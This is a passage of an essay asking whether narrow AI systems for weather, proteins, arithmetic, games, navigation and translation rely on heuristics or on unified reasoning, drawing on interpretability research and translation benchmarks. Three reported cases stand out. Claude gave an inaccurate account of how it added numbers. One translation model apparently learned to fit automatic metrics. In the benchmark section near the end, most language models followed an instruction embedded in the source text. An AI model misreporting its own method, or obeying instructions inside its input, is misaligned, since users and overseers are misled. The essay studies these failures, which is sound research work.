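Tests of whether such networks have learned the physics have had mixed results. In 2024 the atmospheric scientists Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam gave Pangu-Weather, Huawei's model, artificial situations from textbook theory, such as a steady source of heat in the tropics, and it responded much as the theory predicts. But in 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig had found that very small disturbances grew far too slowly in the model, so it failed to reproduce the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow rapidly and eventually make the weather unpredictable. Such disturbances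 hardly affect a forecast's score, because errors in measuring today's weather are much larger, so training did little to correct how the network handles them.

### Storms missing from the training data

Physical equations apply equally to ordinary and record-breaking storms, but a network trained on a few decades of weather might not work equally well for both. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by training versions of the FourCastNet model on data with all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above removed, then having them forecast real Category 5 storms, the strongest kind.

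The model trained without strong cyclones couldn't forecast them accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. This problem didn't show up in its average accuracy on global weather, which was about the same as that of a model trained on everything. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean, the model still had some skill at forecasting them there, so it could apply what it had learned from other oceans.

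An unusual path, like unusual strength, can make a cyclone harder for AI models to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 more accurately than physics-based models overall, but less accurately for rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

In 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues extended the criticism to record-breaking heat, cold and wind, for which the European Centre's physics-based forecast beat several leading AI models. Wessel and colleagues reply that the comparison was unfair because those AI models gave a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes a single forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. A forecast of 39°C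 has an expected squared error of 9, while a forecast of 42°C has one of 18. The network therefore learns to predict 39°C, which is below the record, even though it may have had enough information to give a new record a 50% chance.

Newer AI weather models are probabilistic and produce many possible futures instead of one average. Wessel and colleagues found that these models clearly beat the European Centre's own set of forecasts on extreme heat over land, including record-breaking heat, in every region and at every lead time they tested. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three probabilistic models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use had a larger relative advantage over the physics-based forecasts near cyclones than across the globe.

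These results overturn the claim that AI weather models generally fail on extremes, but they don't contradict Sun and colleagues' experiment. A record temperature in one town may be ordinary elsewhere, and the network can transfer what it learned there. The newer models were also trained on decades of data that included strong cyclones. Another experiment like Sun's would be needed to test whether a probabilistic model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data, anywhere in the world.

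### Knowledge of one domain

AlphaFold 2 learned only from protein sequences and structures, and GraphCast only from data on the state of the atmosphere. They therefore lack the breadth that general cognition requires, yet both led their fields. They also extend the argument from chess and Go to tasks without an exact simulator. A large record of correct answers can replace the simulator if everything needed to predict the answer lies within one domain.

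Protein and weather models can handle proteins and weather they have never seen, so they do more than look up stored answers, and some of what they have learned resembles physics. But in several tests they relied on patterns that normally accompany the physics, and failed when the patterns no longer matched it. Better training has corrected some of these failures, most clearly for extreme heat, so they are not fixed limits of narrow systems.

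How much the remaining gaps matter depends on the user. A biologist who studies natural proteins will rarely meet one whose binding site has changed completely while those of related proteins stayed the same. Such cases make up a large share of the work for someone designing a cancer drug, and may be the ones that matter most, because tumours often become resistant to drugs through mutations in the binding site.

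## Can a collection of shortcuts replace unified reasoning?

A system can become good at a task by accumulating many heuristics, as AlphaFold seems to have done in part, or by learning one procedure that covers every case. Column addition, for example, works for any two numbers. Someone who knows only that two even numbers have an even sum, and that thirty-something plus fifty-something is about ninety, can narrow down the answer and will sometimes get it exactly right.

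The objection about translation assumes that shortcuts run out on the hard inputs. Three predictions help to tell the two routes apart:

- On unfamiliar inputs, a single correct procedure should keep working, while a collection of rules should fail wherever the rules don't apply or point to the wrong answer.
- On a related task, a system with a unified model should need little retraining, because it can reuse what it already works out along the way.
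- On longer problems, rules that the system learned from short ones should fail, perhaps abruptly.

The prediction about length is the least decisive, because a system that carries out a correct procedure unreliably also fails more often on long problems. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, n steps all succeed with probability (1 − e)^n. A person who adds each column correctly 99% of the time will get a 100-column sum right only 37% of the time.

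### How language models add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the procedure that four language models use on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find out which parts of a model mattered, they replaced the activations of one part with those from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, a small set of parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or 1.5% of the total. (A neuron is a single unit of the network, which outputs one number.)

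Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others depended on properties such as whether the first number was even. The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this sort. No single pattern gives the answer, but several together can. For example, if one pattern favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 140 to 160, and a third favours answers ending in 8, only 158 fits all three.

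To check that the model relied on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In another model, Pythia, they switched off the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer, and accuracy dropped almost to zero at every stage of training they examined, so a proper algorithm had not replaced the rules as training went on.

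The problems Llama got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. One limitation is that these models process a number such as 226 as a single unit, without the separate digits that column addition needs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that processes one digit at a time might add differently.

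Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a close relative of a third, and described a much tidier mechanism. In their account, each model represents numbers on a kind of helix. One dimension records a number's rough size, and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 record its position in repeating cycles, so 7, 17 and 27 sit at the same point on the circle of period 10. The model adds two numbers by combining their rotations, like moving the hand of a clock. When the researchers replaced a model's own representation of a number with the matching point on the helix, the replacement kept most of the original's effect on the answer.

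The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different scales. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be getting its input from the circle of period 2, and one that responds to a range of numbers could be getting its input from the line. Under either account, the models make mistakes. On sums of two numbers below 100, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%, whereas a correct algorithm carried out without error would get every sum right.

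In 2025, Anthropic traced addition in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum while the other works out that it ends in 5. If the estimate reliably narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, the last digit identifies it as 95. Shortcuts can therefore combine into an exact method if each is accurate enough. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school. A model's explanation of its method is thus poor evidence of the method it used.

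### A network with one exact method

Small networks sometimes learn a single algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do addition that wraps around at 113, so that 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but nearly all the others wrong, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to almost 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

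By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had learned:

1. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for a few fixed values of k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of a and b, using the identities from school trigonometry, to get those of the angle for a + b.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score that is a sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the right answer.

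The network used five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs more than one because a single cosine barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 out of 1. With k = 35, the same answer scores −0.99, so the sum of the cosines rules it out. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. When they removed everything else instead, performance improved slightly.

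Later work has found similar structure in networks whose internals looked messier. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks that learn multiplication in clock arithmetic do it by adding exponents. On a seven-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that addition networks with seemingly different circuits all carry out versions of one abstract algorithm. An apparent collection of heuristics can therefore be a procedure that researchers haven't yet recognised.

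The clock network is unified but, like a pocket calculator, extremely narrow. It has 113 symbols for numbers and can't represent a 114th.

### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. There are far too many possible games to memorise, yet the moves it proposes are legal more than 99% of the time.

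Researchers found that they could read the contents of each square from the network's activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a linear formula is enough if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Editing the activations to alter a square also changed the network's choice of moves, so the network was using this internal board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

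In 2024, other researchers studied how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board and found many independent rules, each covering a small area. One such rule might be that if someone has just played at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the disc on B4 has probably flipped. The researchers couldn't exclude a compact algorithm working alongside the rules, but their best guess was that the model used only the rules.

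A network can have a world model and still be a bag of heuristics, because the first describes what it represents and the second describes how it computes that representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a network that updates its internal board and then uses that board to find legal moves. A person would apply one rule about trapped discs everywhere on the board, while the network seems to have learned many local versions of it. Finding a world model inside a system therefore doesn't show that a single procedure produced it. A network can also combine heuristics with other methods. The chess engine Leela probably contains plenty of heuristics, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that it also represents its best future moves and depends on them in some positions.

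### Driving through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network that gives good directions has learned the map. The researchers trained transformers on journeys through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each journey was written as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with noise in the street lengths, and a third from random walks. Between 96% and 99% of the routes the networks gave for new journeys were valid, and the first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

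Making legal moves in a game is weak evidence that a program has an internal model of the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and a thousand rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

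The researchers therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network that correctly tracks its location should allow the same onward journeys after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, the one trained on noisy routes 0.05, and the one trained on random wanderings 0.50. The researchers also drew the map implied by the third network's directions, which had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist.

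The shortest-route network handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The network trained on random wanderings still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of the turns were random. Language models had a related problem with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all three seats, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

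In a September 2026 reply, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported a faithful map inside one of the three networks, the one trained on random wanderings. They could identify the current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also recovered where a legal turn would lead in 89% of cases. To check that the network used this map, they edited its activations to represent a different intersection, next to the destination. In a sample of 200 such cases, the network then chose the right final turn for the new position 93% of the time, and it never did so without the edit.

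The errors came from misreading the map. The network stores thousands of intersections in a limited space, so their representations overlap. Late in a long journey, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens, and the network can mistake that position for another intersection. Such situations made up 0.1% of its training but 5.4% of the test that had produced the impossible streets. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the stricter test rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

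These results weaken two of the predictions. Failing on unfamiliar or long inputs doesn't prove that a system lacks a unified model, because it may have the model but lose track of its position within it. In one experiment, moving the destination further away cut the score on the stricter test from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network's activations almost always still showed the correct intersection at the start of the extra stretch.

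The original conclusion is much better supported for the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activations, and recovered where a turn would lead in less than a quarter of cases. Yet the network found the shortest route 97% of the time, probably better than most drivers would do from memory. Something close to a collection of shortcuts was enough for excellent performance on ordinary journeys, though a single wrong turn often made it fail.

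### Planets without gravity

The test of related tasks is harder to explain away as a slip. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. A physicist who could do this would probably know Newton's law, by which the force between a planet and its sun is

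F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers trained the network a little further to predict this force instead of the next position. If it had been using Newton's law, or something equivalent, it should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described those predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all nonsensical, and some didn't involve distance. The same program recovered the correct law when they applied it to a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

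Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello, giving networks a few examples of new questions about positions. The right answers depended only on the board, so a network that relied on the board should have treated any two games that led to the same position alike. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this, no better than an untrained one at 0.71, and it was worse at telling different positions apart. When they retrained a network to write out the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but kept the legal moves the same. Its training had rewarded only legal moves, so little in that training pushed it to keep the rest of the board accurate.

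Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word. The network started with no information about which intervals were close together in space and never learned this accurately, so it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary numerical coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

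The network then learned different things depending on how many earlier positions it received. With a hundred, its activations contained the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. This resembles the approach of Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. With only two positions, the network represented the force almost perfectly. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so the network has to compute the acceleration. If the planet kept going in a straight line, its next position would be 2r₁ − r₀, where r₀ and r₁ are its last two positions, and gravity changes this by roughly the acceleration times the square of the time step.

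Liu and colleagues used a simpler set-up, with one planet, one time step and ideal orbits. They showed that the activations contain the force, but not that the network uses it. Still, the experiment suggests that shortcuts and Newtonian mechanics are not the only options. An ellipse is a compact, unified description of an orbit, and the network that relied on ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that represented forces. But that network does not transfer to questions outside the task, such as what would happen if a second star passed by.

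### Steps in a language model's reasoning

Each network discussed so far handled a single small domain. Anthropic researchers looked for chains of reasoning in a general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by tracing its internal computation. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented Texas and then combined it with the idea of naming a capital, according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the research. It could instead have relied on a stored link from Dallas to Austin.

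To test whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, Anthropic's researchers replaced its representation of Texas with that of California, and the model answered Sacramento. A stored link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced that answer. When they replaced the idea of an opposite with that of a synonym, the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little". The model can therefore combine facts and operations that it stores separately, which is a basic form of transfer. Separate storage also takes far less space than a link for every city and question, since there are only 50 states and a few facts about each.

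However, two steps are a short chain, and the model could be recalling each one. *Language model mysteries revealed* notes that the method captures only part of the computation inside the model. The paper shows that some step-by-step reasoning takes place, but not how much of the model's performance depends on it.

### Proofs of open problems

Much longer chains came in 2026, when general-purpose models began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that every algorithm for a certain NP-complete logic problem takes exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had found the core of another refutation without human input.

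Stored answers can't explain such results, because there was no answer to store. Most experts had believed the hypothesis, so imitating them would have led to the wrong conclusion. Shortcuts that are usually right also tend to fail on long proofs. If a proof has 10,000 steps and each is right 99.9% of the time, the whole proof will be right about once in 22,000 attempts. To succeed, a system must make far fewer mistakes, or notice and repair them. It must also choose its steps well. Ten plausible options at each of a hundred points give 10^100 paths, too many for blind search with a proof checker.

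The proofs are therefore strong evidence of reasoning that works on unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence about what carries out that reasoning. A model that writes down its steps can apply the same simple rules repeatedly, check the results and go back to revise them, as someone following a short set of rules for column addition can add numbers of any length. AlphaZero similarly combined a network's quick judgments with a search that corrected them. The unified reasoning might belong to the whole process of writing, checking and revising, while each judgment inside the network comes from a very large collection of heuristics. Researchers have traced the steps by which much smaller models do sums and answer one-sentence questions, but those findings can't settle how the 2026 systems found their proofs.

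A successful proof shows that a model solved one problem, possibly after many failed attempts. It doesn't show that the same model would reason correctly about every easier problem, or that mathematics needs broad knowledge. The model may have used only its knowledge of mathematics.

### What favours each route

Developers often add a penalty for large weights, so among methods that score equally well, training tends to favour the one that needs the least weight. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain the sudden change in networks like the one that learned clock addition. Memorising needs more weight for every new example, while a general method needs the same amount however many examples there are. To take invented figures, if memorising needs one unit of weight per example and the general method needs 3,000 units in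 total, memorising needs less weight below 3,000 examples and more above that.

This account predicted that a network could lose a general method it had learned. When trained further on a much smaller set of examples, a network that had learned the method returned to memorising and did badly on new examples. With a set near the crossover point, a network ended up with a mixture of memorising and the general method, and got 83% of new examples right. So the outcome depends on the network's capacity relative to the variety of the task. A network with room to spare can store a separate rule for each case, but shared machinery becomes more efficient as the number of examples grows.

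The Manhattan networks suggest that variety in the training data matters more than quantity. The noisy shortest routes supplied over ten times as many journeys as the plain ones, but the resulting network's map was hardly better. Random wanderings, which included unlikely streets and backtracking, produced a good map, though there were three times as many of them as noisy routes, so quantity may have contributed. Othello showed the same pattern. On Vafa and colleagues' tests, a network trained on random legal games kept track of the board well. Championship games, like shortest routes, leave out most of what can happen, and a network trained on them failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves.

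More capacity did not make the Manhattan networks more reliable. On journeys with many detours, a narrower network trained on the same random walks completed 77.5%, compared with 63.1% for the large one. Both had good internal maps, but the narrower network lost track of its location about a third as often.

The remaining influence is how much training rewards exactness. In clock addition, an answer that is off by one earns no credit, and the network learned an exact method. Othello-GPT needed to track only enough of the board to find legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues also tested a network trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, and its map of the streets was the most accurate of all. In ordinary language training, sums make up a tiny share of the text, so a model loses little by getting some of them wrong. A proof checker rejects the whole proof for a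 single bad step, which makes reliable reasoning much more valuable.

Translation strongly favors shared machinery, because people write about so many things in so many combinations. It rewards exactness less strongly, since a fluent translation that gets a detail wrong, such as which uncle is meant, can still score highly.

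## Does superhuman translation require knowledge of the world?

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) gave the classic argument that translation requires knowledge of the world. He imagined a story in which a boy called John finds his toy box, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and most languages have a different word for each. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make the same choice.

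In 1949, Warren Weaver suggested that a machine could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel objected that this works only for readers who already know about pens and boxes, since the text never mentions their sizes. When colleagues proposed giving the machine this knowledge, he replied that it would need a universal encyclopaedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopaedia would not be enough, because people also infer facts as they need them. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, without having memorised that. Bar-Hillel's argument therefore requires the machine to have both breadth and reasoning, the two parts of general cognition.

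He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain any. He concluded that a human editor would always have to check the machine's work for it to match a qualified translator's.

### How a neural translator chooses a meaning

Large language models now translate the sentence about the pen correctly. They do it roughly like this:

1. The network turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers. At this stage, "pen" has the same numbers in every sentence.
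2. In each layer, the network updates these numbers using the other words, a process called attention. For each word, it gives every other word a relevance score s, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of word j is e^(s_j) divided by the sum of e^(s) over all the words. If only "box", "in" and "John" were involved, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, "pen" would take 67% of its new information from "box", 24% from "in" and 9% from "John".
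3. After many layers, the numbers for "pen" represent an enclosure. The network then writes the translation one piece at a time, giving every possible next piece a probability based on the original text and what it has written so far. In French, *parc* (playpen) becomes more likely than *stylo*.

Attention only moves information between words, so the facts about pens and boxes have to be in the network's weights. The network learned these weights from billions of sentences, including some from encyclopaedias. Bar-Hillel assumed that somebody would have to compile this knowledge for the machine, and did not foresee that a network could learn it by being trained to predict text.

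A correct answer is still weak evidence that the network compared sizes. Textbooks have repeated this example for decades, so the solution is probably in the models' training data. A model could also choose the right meaning by word association, because toys and small boys appear near playpens far more often than near writing pens. Bar-Hillel mentioned a better test, the pair "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that chooses meanings by topic will translate "pen" as a writing tool in both sentences, which is right only in the first.

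### Where the knowledge comes in

A program can translate some sentences using only a dictionary and grammar rules. To translate "She bought three white houses" into Spanish as *Compró tres casas blancas*, it has to look up the words, put the adjective after the noun, and make the adjective feminine and plural to match *casas*. It doesn't need any information about what houses are.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) includes the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, also means "sister" and implies a woman. Only men can hold a men's record, so both nurses are men, and the translation needs a different word. The human translator used *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all wrote *sestry*. The only fact needed from outside the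 sentence to work out that the nurses were men was the rule about men's records, which these language models could certainly have stated if asked.

Pronouns cause similar problems. In "The vase didn't fit in the box because it was too small", "it" becomes *elle* in French because it refers to the box, and *boîte* is feminine. If the last word is "big", "it" refers to the vase and becomes *il*. Another sentence in the benchmark begins "He has 2 electrons" and later gives 54 as the number for Xe, so "He" means helium.

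The right translation of a technical term depends on the subject. A German academic submits an *Artikel* or a *Paper* to a conference, but most of the models that Zouhar and colleagues tested wrote *Papier*, which means the material. Translation also depends on social conventions. A Korean fruit seller may politely call an elderly customer "grandmother", and most models translated this literally, which wrongly implies that the two are related. A Thai joke changes the spelling of "elephant" to suggest a short, fat one. The human translator invented "elefat", while one model wrote "Elephant? Chunky!"

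In longer texts, the clue may be far away or missing. One passage from the 2026 WMT, the field's yearly contest, contains praise for someone "travelling beautifully" and regret that things went wrong. The human translator recognised that this was a racehorse and used the Czech word for "galloped". Gemini and GPT wrote that he ran, and Google Translate wrote that he went on a journey.

### The claim of human parity

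In March 2018, Microsoft researchers led by Hany Hassan announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual judges had scored the translations sentence by sentence, and their scores for the machine and for professional translators did not differ significantly.

Later that year, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed the same translations to professional translators. These judges had no significant preference when they compared single sentences for accuracy, but they preferred the human versions when they compared whole articles. Some errors can't be detected in a single sentence. For example, the machine translated one app's name in several ways within an article, and each version looked acceptable by itself.

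Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese test texts were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On texts first written in Chinese, the human translators were better.

These studies refuted the claim about one system and showed how to run a fairer comparison, using whole documents originally written in the source language. WMT now uses such documents.

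### Results from WMT25

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest between 60 systems across 30 language pairs. Teams submitted 36 of the systems, and the organisers added 24 language models and online services. To make the test harder, they used a program that predicts from a text alone how badly machines will translate it, and kept the most difficult news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts. For 16 of the pairs, bilingual annotators marked the errors in the leading systems' translations, and for most of those pairs they also scored each passage out of 100.

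Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the best machine translations in 14 of the 16 pairs, and matched or beat the professional translation in ten. Professional translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that included them. The table gives average scores for six of the pairs. The last column shows the best fine-tuned model, meaning an existing language model that a team trained further on translation.

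| English into | Professional translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 (Shy-hunyuan-MT) |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 90.0 (Algharb) |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 85.7 (Algharb) |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.6 (Wenyiil) |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 (Shy-hunyuan-MT) |

Algharb has 14 billion weights and Shy-hunyuan-MT has 7 billion, both small for modern language models. They competed well in widely used languages, which have plenty of training data, and fell behind in Estonian and Icelandic. Automatic scoring had put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that it did worse with human judges because its developers had trained it to score well on similar automatic metrics.

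The results show that machines can beat ordinary professional work, but not that they can beat the best human experts. Translation agencies supplied one version of each text, without the editing that a published novel or a sworn translation may get. The annotators' own preferences may also have affected the rankings, and their scores for Chinese agreed only weakly with each other. But in a closer check of the Serbian translations, a researcher with translation experience marked 40 documents again and found that Gemini made clearly fewer errors than the human translator. Exceptionally natural passages covered 4.2% of the words in the human version and about 3.5% in Gemini's.

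Knowledge of the world should matter most in translating literature. Bar-Hillel wrote in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954) that a translator of novels needs imagination and some knowledge of the author's life and culture and of the society in the book. Yet in 11 of the 12 language pairs from English that annotators scored out of 100, the top system did better on fiction than on news, speech or social media. This is poor evidence that machines have mastered literature, because the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story and the organisers had too few stories to select the hardest. Counting errors also rewards an accurate translation that loses the author's voice.

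The next contest, held in Budapest in October 2026, was less suited to comparing machines with people. WMT (2026) planned to have human judges compare systems in 23 translation directions, but many of these would have no human translation. For the rest, it encouraged translators to correct a machine's draft, so a system that beat such a translation would have beaten a mixture of human and machine work.

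### The hard tail

Zouhar and colleagues built their benchmark to find sentences that models mistranslate but that don't show up in average scores. Between May and September 2026, volunteers submitted 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Each example included a correct translation and rules for checking other translations, such as a rule that the word for "nurse" must not imply a woman. The organisers accepted an example only if at least eight of ten leading models failed it and a reviewer agreed that an expert could translate it.

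The language model Gemma 4 applied the rules to translations of a selection of 911 examples. The human translations passed 99% of the time, compared with 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol's and 3% for Google Translate's. Translations by TranslateGemma, the best model specialised for translation, passed 9% of the time.

These numbers make the gap look larger than it is, because the selection guaranteed that most of the models would fail and that the human translation would pass. But models that the volunteers never saw also did badly; GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, passed 21%. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

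A machine that scored two percentage points above people on ordinary texts and 55 points below them on texts like these would still score higher on average if fewer than about one text in 28 were that hard. Nobody has measured the real share of such texts, the figure Bar-Hillel said he didn't have. For many pairs of major languages, "superhuman" may therefore fairly describe average performance compared with ordinary professionals, but the best systems of mid-2026 were well below human level on the hard texts.

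Judges may also overlook the errors. Zouhar and colleagues had bilingual annotators rate translations of 317 of the examples. Before seeing the rules, the annotators gave the human translations an average of 81 out of 100 and Gemini's 77. After seeing the rules, they gave them 91 and 68. Language models were worse judges. Without the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own translations 95 and the human ones 91.

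This limits what a system can gain by checking its own work. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that write a series of revised translations, compare them in pairs and vote for the best. The method clearly improved results on the WMT25 texts. But it can't fix the sentence about the nurses if every draft uses *sestry* or the judge doesn't detect the difference.

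Zouhar and colleagues found that language models did much better when told what to look for. Across the models tested this way, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90% when the prompt included the human-written rules, but only to 13% when the models wrote their own rules first. Some rules give away the answer, so the 90% partly measures how well models follow instructions. Still, the models could usually write a correct translation but lacked the ability to notice the problem. The WMT26 contest on technical terms apparently had a similar result, since Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists its findings under the title "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them".

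The benchmark tests breadth of knowledge more than reasoning. When Zouhar and colleagues had a language model label the sources of difficulty, it gave 2,329 labels for knowledge such as cultural references, conventions and slang, and 1,861 for choosing the right sense or style. Only 83 were for cases where the translator has to reason about the sentence itself. One of these is the Italian for "How do you say *formaggio* in English?", which becomes pointless if the translator turns *formaggio* into "cheese". Reasoning can matter under the other labels too, as it does in the nurses example, but knowing a very large number of facts and expressions would be enough to handle much of what the model labelled.

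### Need or convenience

General-purpose models led on both average quality and the hard examples, but most of the specialised systems they beat were adapted from general models. All but one of the teams in WMT25 used generative language models. Algharb, for example, is a version of Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen 3 fine-tuned for translation, and it probably kept much of Qwen 3's broad knowledge.

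A fair test would need a network trained only to translate. The closest system in WMT25 was Meta's NLLB, which scored 24 in Icelandic and 76 in Bhojpuri, compared with Gemini's 78 and 95. But NLLB dates from 2022, has only 3.3 billion weights and learned mainly from isolated sentences. Its lower scores could be due to its age and size as much as to its narrow training.

General training is not enough for the hard cases either. Cohere's general-purpose Command A passed 1.9% of the benchmark examples, while the version tuned for translation passed 3.1%. The strongest models outperformed other general-purpose models as well as specialised ones. Extra computation may explain part of their lead. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated intermediate reasoning before answering in WMT25, and Kocmi and colleagues could not tell how much that had helped.

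Translating the main WMT25 test texts cost $251 with Gemini, $32 with GPT-4.1 and about a dollar with the smallest models. Companies therefore have a reason to keep building specialised translators, such as Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026), even if a general model is slightly better.

Broad abilities can even cause translation errors. One English text in the benchmark, to be translated into French, begins with a bracketed note that the target language should be Japanese. The note is part of the text, so it should appear in French. Most of the language models followed it and translated the rest into Japanese, while Google Translate translated the text correctly. A translator that follows instructions in its input is a problem for anyone who, like Drexler, regards translation as a typical bounded service.

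The missing experiment is to train a network as large as the leading models only on translations, then test it on new sentences like the one about the nurses. If it did as well as a general-purpose model, general training would be convenient but not necessary. The network might still have acquired broad knowledge, because people translate texts about athletics, chemistry and almost everything else.

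## Does superhuman forecasting require a broad model of the world?

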